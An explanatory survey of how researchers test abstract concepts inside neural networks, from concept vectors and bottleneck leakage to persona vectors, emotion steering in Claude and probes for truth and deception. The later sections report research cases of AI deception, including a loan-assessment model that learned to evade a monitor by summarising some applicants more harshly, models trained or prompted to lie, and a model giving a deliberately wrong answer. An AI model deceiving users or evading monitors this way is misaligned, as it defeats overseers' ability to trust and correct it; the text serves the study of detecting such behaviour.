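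Related concepts often received the same symbols. When another model had to decide whether a picture showed an oath or a promise, it was right 47% of the time, about the same as guessing. The pictures Ghosh and colleagues generated show justice holding balanced scales and bias as the same scales, tilted. If a classifier detects scales but not their angle, its vectors for justice and bias could therefore be very similar.

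De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, measured how narrow these choices are. They had four generators draw 28,000 pictures from prompts such as "a successful person" and "an unsuccessful person", and grouped the pictures by the situation they showed. If a share π_c of the pictures shows situation c, the effective number of situations is

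N = 1 / Σ π_c².

If 40 pictures show offices and 10 show stages, N = 1/(0.8² + 0.2²), or about 1.5 rather than 2, because most of the pictures show offices. The generators averaged about 3.5 situations per value. The average was 15.2 when people in several countries listed typical situations in which the same values mattered to them. People connected success with athletic training and exams as well as careers, while 62.8% of the generated pictures of a successful person showed a man in a suit at an office desk.

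The early vector for "CEO" seems to have relied on much the same proxy. The pictures also mix success with gender, since 81.2% of the successful people were male. If a company used these pictures to test whether its hiring software responds to signs of success, a high score could mean that the software responds to suits, desks or men.

Generated pictures are more useful when the user names the proxies. A user can save a great deal of work by generating 50 pictures of hearts and 50 of embraces for separate tests, or the same scene with and without an embrace, and checking the results against a few photographs.

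When a typed phrase and a set of generated images give the same result, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models behind both learned from captioned pictures and may have picked up the same stereotypes. A better check uses photographs labeled with information from outside the picture, such as photographs of couples who said privately whether they love each other. Generated pictures can't have such labels, because the couples in them don't exist and only the word in the prompt makes the pictures examples of love.

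## Do methods that build in or discover concepts avoid the problem?

A user who derives a concept vector from words still has to choose the concept and trust another model's pictures of it. Some researchers have instead labelled one large dataset for everyone to use, built named concepts into the model, or let an algorithm find concepts that nobody specified. Each of these methods still requires examples in the input medium, but at a different stage.

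### A fixed list of labels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) looks for a name for each channel in a network. The researchers assembled the Broden collection for this purpose, mostly from pictures in which annotators had outlined the things they labelled. For each channel, they mark the areas where its activation is among the highest 0.5% and compare them with the outlines for each label. The score is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in either. If a channel marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 80, and 30 pixels belong to both, the score for "lamp" is 30/150 = 0.2. A score above 0.04 counts as a match, and the channel gets the label with the highest score.

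The user needs no concept set, but the method can only assign names from Broden, which has labels for 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Bau and colleagues point out that a channel for a concept missing from Broden will not score well. If a channel responded to celebrations, the method might label it "candle" or give it no name at all. Adding "celebration" to Broden would require someone to label pictures of celebrations, as a TCAV user would have had to do.

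Even for visible things, the automatic names were only moderately reliable. Raters looked at the image patches that activated a channel most and judged whether a name described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of one network, they accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the names written by people but only 37% of the automatic ones, partly because Broden had too few labels for simple colours and textures.

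### When a concept score carries something else

A concept bottleneck model needs a label for every concept on its training pictures. A developer could include "the couple love each other" as a concept by getting the labels from the couples themselves. However, the model still has to predict that label from the pixels, and if the pixels don't reveal it, training can make the concept's score carry other information, which researchers call leakage.

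Suppose a model has to tell beach weddings from church weddings using only one concept, love. Its first part scores love from the picture, and its second part predicts the venue from that score. Half the couples at each kind of venue love each other, and every couple stands side by side, so the pictures show no sign of love. The best estimate of love is then 0.5 for every picture, and the second part can only guess the venue. But developers often train both parts together, with one penalty for wrong concepts and another for wrong classes. If the first part gives beach pictures a love score of 0.51 and church pictures 0.49, the second part can identify every venue. The average concept penalty, −log of the probability given to the true label, rises only from 0.6931 to 0.6933. To the user, the model appears to classify weddings by love, although the score contains information only about the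 venue.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes a measure of this. For a predicted score ĉ, its true label c and the class y, the version that Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, use is

leakage = max(0, I(ĉ; y)/H(y) − I(c; y)/H(y)).

H(y) is the uncertainty about the class, 1 bit in the example. The love score removes all of this uncertainty and the true label removes none, so the leakage is 1, the highest possible value. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) concludes that such a score cannot be interpreted as the probability that the concept is present.

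Leakage can be large even when the concepts are visible and the model predicts them well. Alshami and colleagues tested bottleneck models on PartImageNet, where 40 object-part labels have to distinguish 158 classes. A classifier given the true labels was right only about 12% of the time, because the labels are too coarse to separate the classes. Yet bottleneck models with graded concept scores reached 71 to 75%, close to the 77% of an ordinary network. Most of their accuracy must therefore have come from information other than which parts were present. Models that passed on only a yes or no for each part reached 9 to 10% and had almost no measured leakage.

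Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, report the opposite, that yes-or-no concepts leak more than graded ones. One possible reason for the difference is that rounding is less dependable for an abstract concept that the model can't predict. In the wedding example, rounding the scores gives "yes" for every beach and "no" for every church, which removes none of the leak. In PartImageNet, the models predicted the parts with at least 98% accuracy, so a yes or no could carry little other information. Users should at least check how accurate the concept predictions are, which in the wedding example would be no better than guessing.

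A low leakage score also doesn't guarantee that a model predicts the class from its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard bottleneck model had a leakage score of 0.052 and an energy-based variant had 0.002, but the variant predicts the class from the image instead.

A model can predict concepts accurately without using the right part of the image. Alshami and colleagues measured how much of the evidence for a concept lay inside the outline of the part the concept names. With one common method for locating the evidence, the average was 26 to 40% for birds, depending on the model, and 11 to 17% for PartImageNet. Some of the shortfall is due to small parts and to coarse maps of where the evidence lies. But in bird pictures edited to swap one feature for another, the models detected the new feature only 28 to 34% of the time, which was worse than chance. They seem to have learned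 which features usually go with each species. Sinha and Zhang also describe an experiment in which models still gave values for concepts that the researchers had completely covered up.

### Concepts written by a language model

Labelling every picture is expensive, so many researchers now have a language model write the concepts and a vision-language model match them to pictures. The language model can propose concepts that a camera cannot record. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), GPT-3 wrote 177 candidate concepts for a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. The researchers then removed long phrases, near-duplicates and concepts missing from the training pictures, and finally concepts that the trained model did not seem to represent.

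Such filters let through many unsuitable concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) lists concepts that passed the filters of three methods for classifying bird photographs. All three lists included sounds, such as "loud, rasping voice", and one included a remark about the painter Grandma Moses.

A photograph can carry information about a bird's voice, because species that look different also sound different. A score for "loud, rasping voice" might therefore be fairly accurate, but it would still be misleading as an explanation. The model would have to recognise something like the species to infer the voice, so it could not have used the voice to recognise the species. If a bottleneck for dog breeds contained "loyal", its score would have the same problem and would also be harder to check, because loyalty, unlike a voice, cannot be recorded.

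Later work has tried to exclude non-visual concepts. *Concept Bottleneck with Visual Concept Filtering for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2023) introduces a score for whether a concept contains visual information. *V2C-CBM* (2025) starts from common words instead of a language model's phrases and uses unlabelled pictures to remove words that are not visual. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) returns to a language model. For a collection with 100 classes, the model produced about 26 concepts per class, of which 17 remained after filtering. Five runs of the process produced vocabularies that overlapped only moderately in meaning, so the concepts available for an explanation depend partly on chance.

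Better filters make the remaining concepts easier to trust by removing those that pictures give no evidence for. A perfect filter would therefore leave a concept bottleneck model without concepts such as love or equality, unless they had visible signs.

### Pieces of pictures

Discovery methods don't require the user to supply a concept. ACE, which Amirata Ghorbani, Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2019, cuts the images of a class into segments of several sizes and passes each segment through the network as a separate image. It then groups segments with similar activations and uses each group as a concept set for TCAV. For zebras, one group might contain patches of stripes and another patches of grass.

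The concepts the method finds are pieces of pictures. From wedding photographs, it could extract veils, bouquets and joined hands. But if two people exchange a glance across a room, a segment small enough to exclude the rest of the scene will contain only one of them. Sinha and Zhang describe methods of this kind as limited to visually grounded concepts. Lee and colleagues note that someone also has to label what such a method finds. A person looking at a group of joined hands may call it "hands", "affection" or "marriage", and the clustering gives no reason to prefer one name over the others.

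### Naming the features of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder doesn't cut up the picture, so its features can in principle stand for anything that the activations encode, including a mood or a relation between people. But the same restriction applies when someone has to say what a feature means. In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,500 features from a vision model's activations for photographs of clothes. They explain each feature by showing a few image crops that activate it most. If the crops all show collars, a viewer can easily name the feature "collar", even though it might stand for formality.

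Naming a feature from its strongest examples can make the name too narrow. Suppose a feature activates at about 9 for weddings, 6 for graduations and 5 for funerals. If the collection has a few hundred weddings, the top 20 pictures will all be weddings, and anyone who looks only at those will name the feature "wedding" and miss that it also responds to graduations and funerals. Looking at pictures from the middle of the activation range would correct this mistake, but it would not show whether the feature stands for ceremonies or for rows of people in formal clothes.

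Automatic naming can exclude abstract names from the start. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), a model describes the pictures that activate a feature, and a language model turns the descriptions for the top 20 into candidate names. The instructions limit the output to the object's appearance and visual features. If a feature represented loyalty, this procedure would probably name it something like "brown fur and floppy ears".

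There is little direct evidence on how reliable names are for abstract features, but Alshami and colleagues found problems with verbal descriptions even for features of birds and parts of objects. They tested an existing measure in which a vision-language model describes the regions that activate a feature in its top 15 pictures. Descriptions that differ widely are supposed to mean that the feature mixes several meanings. By this measure, all the models they tested had highly mixed features, whereas people in earlier studies found the features of several of these models mostly consistent. Alshami and colleagues blame the descriptions, which can miss fine visual details or give different-looking things the same name.

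The replacement measure compares the regions by their DINOv2 activations, without using words, and counts a feature as mixed if the regions fall into clearly separate visual groups. The results agreed better with the studies of people, but the measure would misjudge an abstract feature. If a model had a single feature for equality that responded to both balanced scales and a row of hands, the two kinds of picture would form separate groups, and the feature would count as a mixture. Their shared meaning would be the only evidence that they belong together, and the measure does not take meaning into account.

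A map of where a feature is active also does not establish what the feature means, as the "Elsewhere" features for rabbits show. As with the "CEO" vector, a better check is to test the feature on pictures that fit its name but lack the usual proxy, such as a formal occasion where nobody wears a collar.

Some researchers also question whether a concept has to be a single direction, as both TCAV and sparse autoencoders assume. An arrow's angle, for example, is circular, so a network may represent it with two numbers. An autoencoder might then split it into features such as "points up" and "points right", which nobody would recognize as one concept. Bhattacharjee inserted objects more successfully with a distribution than with a single direction. If models spread abstract concepts over many layers, as Deng and colleagues suspect, an autoencoder trained on one layer would find only part of each.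 Lee and colleagues list alternatives such as clusters, regions and curved surfaces, but these are harder to interpret. A more complex shape would not necessarily make an abstract concept easier to name, either.

### Teaching chess concepts without names

A model may also have concepts that people have no word for. McGrath and colleagues could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, but such tests can find only concepts that people already have, and may leave much of a strong chess network unexplained. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50 to 65% accuracy from the deeper ones.

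Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and human players did not. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations along the continuation it preferred, z⁺, with those along an inferior one, z⁻. They looked for a vector v such that

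v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, and that used as few activations as possible. Such a vector stands for something that AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of. They reversed the inequality to find things that a plan avoids. To favour advanced ideas, they used positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

This produced many vectors. The researchers tested each one by teaching it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in the relevant positions. They trained this student on some positions that fitted the vector and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the vectors. In the examples they report, the student improved much more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers then kept only vectors that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from those of human grandmasters,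 which removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first tried puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for them, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of a concept. The table shows how often they found AlphaZero's move.

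| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated to the same square. The pawn move had weakened the black king enough that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which players normally avoid. Another puzzle for the same concept involved quite different moves, and the researchers admit it is not immediately clear what exactly the two have in common. Still, the grandmaster who studied this concept solved two of four puzzles after studying it, up from none of four before.

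Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it involved so few players. They also acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned only to expect strange moves. They think this is less likely for players who look for unusual ideas all the time, but the design can't rule it out, because no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles as a control. The evidence is stronger for the artificial student than for the grandmasters because the student's test included a comparison with random positions. The method also assumes that concepts are directions, so it may have missed concepts that aren't.

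If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them from chess positions, the same kind of input AlphaZero takes. A position contains everything relevant to the concept, and an expert can study it without having a name for that concept. A similar lesson about justice, taught with photographs, would be much harder to evaluate because a new photograph doesn't come with a correct answer, like the best move AlphaZero could supply for every new puzzle.

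### New words for a model's concepts

Even a concept that people can learn from examples is hard to discuss without a name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose new words for such concepts, and their argument extends to concepts that seem familiar. For example, in 2017 OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" whose activation corresponded fairly well to whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would label its concept something like "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

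One objection is that people can describe a new concept with the words they have. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but argue that long descriptions are awkward to use and combine. People can build "houseboat" and "courthouse" from "house", which would be cumbersome if they had to use its definition instead. This is a good reason to want a short name, but it also means a missing word may cause inconvenience more often than it prevents understanding.

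*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that gives a language model one new word and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. The researchers tested the method on Gemma-3-4B, a small language model. To teach a word for flattery, for instance, they paired requests for that kind of answer with flattering answers. They then asked the model what the word meant and replaced the word with the model's description or a synonym. The table shows how far each moved the model from its usual behaviour (0%) to that of the training examples (100%).

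| Kind of answer | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Uses "like" very often | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of seven kinds | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions worked well on average but missed most of the effect for "like", even though anyone could describe that habit in a few words. Some synonyms worked for reasons people would not have guessed. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant one-sentence answers, and asking for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers. A name that a model supplies can therefore affect its behaviour even if people can't tell from the name what the concept is.

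These experiments don't yet show that new words can convey concepts people lack, because the researchers defined all seven kinds of answer in English before they trained the words. Training each word also required 700 questions with answers that showed the concept. A language model can use flattering text as examples of flattery, but an image classifier's examples would have to be pictures, and it has no sentences in which to use a new word.

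New words therefore address the part of the limit that comes from language. AlphaZero's concepts have good examples but no name, so naming them would make them easier to discuss. Love already has a name, but an image model's examples of it are pictures of hearts, embraces and weddings. Calling a feature "love_M" would warn people not to equate it with love, but they would still have to use pictures to find out which of these things it responds to.

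## Are abstract concepts testable when the input is text?

A language model accepts the words "love", "deception" and "not" as input. A user who wants examples of love can collect letters and stories, or have another model write a thousand of them, without using pictures of hearts or embraces as stand-ins. However, texts about deception differ from texts that deceive, and a vector built from one kind may not detect the other.

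### Directions from contrasting texts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer produces a list of activations for every token. Researchers turn a text into a single point by averaging its tokens' activations or by using only those of the last token, which can draw on everything before it. As with TCAV, they can then compute a direction from the averages of two sets of texts, such as answers written under opposite instructions or stories about different emotions.

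Most of these studies test a direction by steering, which means adding the vector to the activations while the model generates text and checking whether the text changes. Unlike TCAV, steering has no class score to measure, so another language model usually rates how strongly each answer expresses the concept.

### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions for character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with the user. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure needs nothing from the user except a description of the trait in ordinary language. It has four steps:

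1. A language model turns the description into pairs of opposite instructions. *Steering at the Source* (2026) prints a pair for "evil", in which one instruction asks for malice and the other for ethical, helpful answers.
2. The model under test answers the same questions under both instructions. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows the original method, uses five versions of each instruction and 20 questions.
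3. A second model scores the answers from 0 to 100. *Persona Matters* keeps an answer only if it scores at least 50 both for showing the intended trait and for coherence.
4. At each layer, the researchers average the activations over each answer's tokens, then subtract the average for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it.

Researchers steer the model by adding αv to its activations at a chosen layer, where v is that layer's vector and α sets the strength. At α = 1, this moves the average activation for answers without the trait to the average for answers with it.

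The method is easy to repeat for many traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied it to 240, including "speculative" and "acerbic". In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits on two models with public parameters, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They raised α in steps from 0 to 2.5 and had gpt-oss-20b score how strongly each answer showed the trait. They called a trait steerable if its score started below 70 out of 100 and rose by at least 10 points. The gains in the table are averages over all traits of each kind.

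| Kind of trait | Traits | Steerable in Qwen3-8B | Gain | Steerable in gpt-oss-20b | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician, such as empathy | 17 | 10 | 18.4 | 10 | 11.6 |
| General, such as sarcasm | 19 | 16 | 21.4 | 7 | 11.3 |
| Teacher, such as patience | 8 | 2 | 8.1 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Agent, such as resourcefulness | 9 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 | 2.4 |

The low gains for agents do not mean that the models lack a concept of resourcefulness. Both models already showed all nine of these traits strongly without steering, which left little room for an increase. The largest gains were for traits the models normally avoid, such as exaggeration and sycophancy.

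One of the two models under test also produced the scores. Zeng and colleagues compared its scores with GPT-4.1-mini's on answers from a third model, and found similar trends for the three traits they checked. The direction of the effects is therefore believable, but the exact gains are less so.

gpt-oss-20b could process the word "evil", but extracting a vector for the trait required examples of evil answers, a problem image researchers would recognise. When the instruction contained the word, the model refused to write the answers, so there were no positive examples and no vector. Zeng and colleagues instead extracted a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model and added it to the original, which then showed the trait.

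### Emotion concepts in Claude

In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Goldenberg (2026) reports in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that they found 171 internal representations, for states such as curiosity, frustration and desperation. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), related emotions had similar representations, and the main differences between representations corresponded roughly to valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). Steering with these representations changed Claude's preferences and how often it misbehaved.

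Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, followed the same story-based method with three smaller models that also accept images. They had language models write stories for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. For each story they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, which skips the opening. If μ_e is the average for emotion e, the vector starts as

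d_e = μ_e − (average of μ over all six emotions).

The subtraction removes whatever the six sets have in common, including the style of a short story and anything shared by all six emotions. The anger vector therefore represents "angry rather than sad, afraid and so on", not "emotional rather than calm". The researchers then removed the main directions along which neutral texts vary and scaled the vector to length 1.

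They built a second group of vectors in the same way from pictures, mostly of faces. The story vector and the picture vector for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31, but they had similar effects when the researchers added them to a model's activations for a photograph of a face. In Qwen3-VL, adding a picture vector raised the log-probability of the added emotion by 4.96 on average (a roughly 140-fold increase in probability) and lowered that of the other five emotions by 1.43. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Steering changed the emotion the model named for 47% of the photographs in one collection, but the gender it named for only 2%.

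So for these emotions, stories can replace pictures in a model trained on both. But all six have familiar facial expressions, and love is not among them. The choice of examples mattered more than the choice of model. On a scale where 1 means that the six vectors are related to each other in the same way, the median was 0.99 for different models given the same examples and 0.90 for the same model given different examples. One collection of faces put disgust closer to happiness and fear closer to anger, while the other sources mostly paired disgust with anger and fear with surprise.

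The sizes of steering effects are also hard to compare between models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered nine models, and all of them responded in the expected direction. At similar steering strengths, the measured change ranged from 17 in one model to 7,591 in another. Much of this variation came from how unevenly the models' activations are spread out rather than from how strongly they represent emotions.

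### Mention, portrayal and instance

A text can relate to an abstract concept in at least three ways. It can mention the concept, as in "deception is wrong". It can portray the concept in a character, as in a story about a swindler. Or it can be an instance of the concept, like a letter written to cheat its reader.

Text has an advantage over photographs in portraying abstract concepts. An author can state that two characters love each other, and nobody can show that the label "love" is wrong. An author can also write that two sisters inherited equal shares, which a photograph of them would not show.

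Text can also be an instance of some concepts, such as sycophancy. An answer full of praise for the user is flattering regardless of why the model wrote it, so a persona vector for sycophancy comes from real examples. Steering with that vector adds evidence, because the steered answers are flattering too. The examples of "evil" are less clear, since a model instructed to write malicious answers may only be playing a part. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses portrayal openly. It describes a character, Alex, as cruel in one version and kind in the other, and has the model continue a text that begins "If Alex".

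The findings on Claude suggest that portrayals of emotion and a model's own behaviour are connected. *Functional Emotion Without Character* reports that Claude represents the present speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, and that its representations of the present speaker's emotions overlap with those from third-person stories. A vector derived from stories about desperate people may therefore also respond to something in Claude's own part of a conversation. That response would not settle whether Claude's state is an instance of desperation. Anthropic claimed only that Claude has states that function like emotions, not that it feels anything. Goldenberg considers the evidence mixed even for such functional states, because the representations influence Claude's output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals.

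Deception is the clearest example of why the distinction matters for a test. Suppose a layer has three activations. The first is 1 if the text is about deception, the second is 1 if an instruction tells the model to deceive, and the third is 1 if the model's reply contradicts what it believes. An ordinary honest reply has activations (0, 0, 0). Subtracting these from the activations for stories about liars gives the vector (1, 0, 0), and subtracting them from those for instructed lies gives (1, 1, 1). If the baseline is instead truthful replies to the same instruction, the vector for instructed lies is (0, 0, 1). The table shows the dot product of each vector with the activations for four kinds of text.

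| Text | Activations | Stories about liars | Instructed lies | Lies against truthful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story about a liar | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Instructed lie | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Truthful reply despite the instruction | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| The model's own, uninstructed lie | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The vector from stories misses the model's own lie completely. The vector from instructed lies detects it, but scores a truthful reply even higher. Only the matched comparison isolates the lie. This works here because the example assumes that instructed and uninstructed lies share an activation. To find out whether they do in a real model, researchers need examples of uninstructed lies.

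### Why labelled deception is hard to obtain

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that examples reliably labelled as deceptive or honest were missing. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. Labelling a reply as deceptive in this sense requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do, and they describe several ways existing labels can be wrong.

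Deceptive behaviour may be only a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without planning to, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model trained to assess loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to summarise the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned this, or just picked up a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly. One way to tell the difference is to vary what the model can infer about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

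A model that says something false may also be acting. In one test of honesty, the instructions cast the model as a secret service agent who guards a facility under the White House and must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, then gave a false assurance. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, but the model may have been playing a part, as an actor does, without trying to fool anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write such instructions, it often named AI safety researchers or machine-learning engineers. It rarely named them when the instructions came from real applications.

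In another test, a user says that a correct answer to a biology question would help build a weapon, and allows only a single letter as a reply. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then wrote that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. This is hardly deception, since the model disclosed that its answer was false, and the wrong letter may simply have been a way to refuse within the required format.

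The instructions can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. Gemini also almost always dropped the roles from the honesty test, such as the guard's, when told that it could stop roleplaying. If a researcher labels "I am Qwen" as a lie because Gemini identifies itself correctly elsewhere, the label may be wrong, since Gemini may sincerely believe the statement.

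Targeting lies instead of deception makes examples easier to get, but it doesn't solve these problems, since a lie also depends on what the model believes. It also leaves out some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably mislead people with statements that are not false, so a detector of falsehoods would miss this deception.

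### Newer sources of labels

Researchers have since tried to establish what a model believes before labelling its replies. Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by language models, already did this in a simple way. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model gave it under instructions to deceive and gets the same statement right at other times. This rule excludes honest mistakes, but it covers only lies that the model was instructed to tell.

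*Telling FIBS* (2026) avoids direct instructions to lie. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question ten times and keep the question only if all ten answers agree. They then add a hint that points to another answer, and label the reply deceptive if the model switches to it. They discard questions where a reply mentions the hint, so that nobody can infer the label from the text alone. This left 197 to 601 questions per model, and the paper concludes that probes can catch deception that models do not put into words. These labels are better than those from roleplay, but the objection about changed beliefs still applies, because a model that follows the hint may have changed its mind about the answer.

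Another approach is to train a model to lie. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, created 13 such models and verified their hidden beliefs in their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In tests on 31 models that were prompted to lie, four kinds of detector all worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained liars, every detector based on activations or word probabilities became much less accurate. Only a judge that read the chain of thought still did well, with an accuracy of 0.82 averaged over lies and honest replies. Cooney points out that this partly reflects how he chose the models, since he could verify a belief only if it was readable in the chain of thought. Smith and colleagues had warned that labels verified this way favour detectors of deception that a model puts into words.

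These results suggest that prompted and trained lies differ inside a model, at least in the features that the detectors use. They don't show which is closer to a lie that a model tells for its own reasons.

Researchers also disagree about what a probe learns from instructions to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains probes on identical statements that follow either "Pretend you are an honest person" or "Pretend you are a deceptive person", and concludes that the probes detect intent rather than particular content. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) finds that probes of this kind did not rank a model's actual lies consistently. They could also tell the two instructions apart when the reply made no claim and so could not be a lie. Such a probe may instead have learned that someone asked for deception, like the vector (1, 1, 1) in the example. Using identical statements rules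 out differences in their wording, but it can't show whether the probe detects the intention or the instruction that always accompanies it.

### Truth and the word "not"

Many proposed lie detectors rely on a simpler concept, truth. The user collects true and false statements, trains a probe to separate them by the activations they produce, and applies the probe to the model's own outputs. The user can label "Tripoli is a city in Libya" without guessing at anyone's intentions. The probe can still learn something other than truth from the training statements.

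Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this with negation. They trained probes on a Llama model's activations for plain statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics, then tested them on topics left out of training. They repeated the test with negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Finally, they added to the training set both the plain versions of the test statements and negated statements on another topic. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three layers they tested.

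| Statements tested | Plain | Negated, trained on plain only | Negated, with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that goes with truth in plain statements but not in general.

For example, let a be 1 if the city is in the country that the sentence names, and let b be 1 if the sentence contains "not". The true statements are "Paris is in France" (1, 0) and "Paris is not in Japan" (0, 1), and the false ones are "Paris is in Japan" (0, 0) and "Paris is not in France" (1, 1). As with the two lamps, a statement is true when exactly one of a and b is 1. In statements without "not", b is always 0, so a probe can classify them all correctly using a alone. That probe gets every negated statement wrong. Adding negated statements to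 the training set doesn't help a linear probe until some layer of the model has combined a and b.

Later results fit this explanation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on plain facts were nearly perfect on them from the fourth layer onwards. On negated versions of those facts, the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked almost every false statement above every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. A user who tested only plain statements would have had no reason to prefer a middle layer to an early one.

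The model matters as well as the layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questioned the 2023 conclusion and proposed that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. *Represented but misread* (2026) supports this by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. It uses d′ to measure how well a probe separates true from false statements, where 0 means no separation and a negative value means the probe reverses them. For probes trained on simple statements and tested on negated ones, d′ was −1.28 for base OLMo 2 and −1.43 for base Apertus. After fine-tuning, it was +0.69 and +3.05, respectively. The probes for the base models had apparently learned whether the city and the country belong together.

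Yet probes could recover the truth of every negated statement from the base models' activations, so the models had encoded it. The direction found from the plain statements was a different one. Whether a city and a country belong together was a proxy for truth, as an embrace can be for love, even though every statement was labeled correctly.

Like negation, a change in conversation format can make a probe fail. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements worked fairly well on short conversations that end with a lie, but very poorly on longer ones in which the lie comes earlier. Users can fix each failure by adding examples of the change that caused it, but only if they have thought of that change.

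### Do models that have seen pictures handle concrete words differently?

If text can express abstract and concrete concepts equally well, a model trained only on text might treat them alike, and training on pictures might help mainly with concrete words. *Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) tested this by comparing two Llama language models with vision-language models built on them. All the test questions were text, so any benefit from pictures had to come from training. The researchers scored each question's concreteness by averaging Brysbaert and colleagues' ratings of its words.

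The smaller vision model answered 77.5% of the questions correctly, against 68.0% for its counterpart, and the larger one answered 85.5%, against 78.8%. The vision models did better at every level of concreteness, and their advantage was largest on the most concrete questions. When the larger models rated words for concreteness, the vision model's ratings were somewhat closer to people's.

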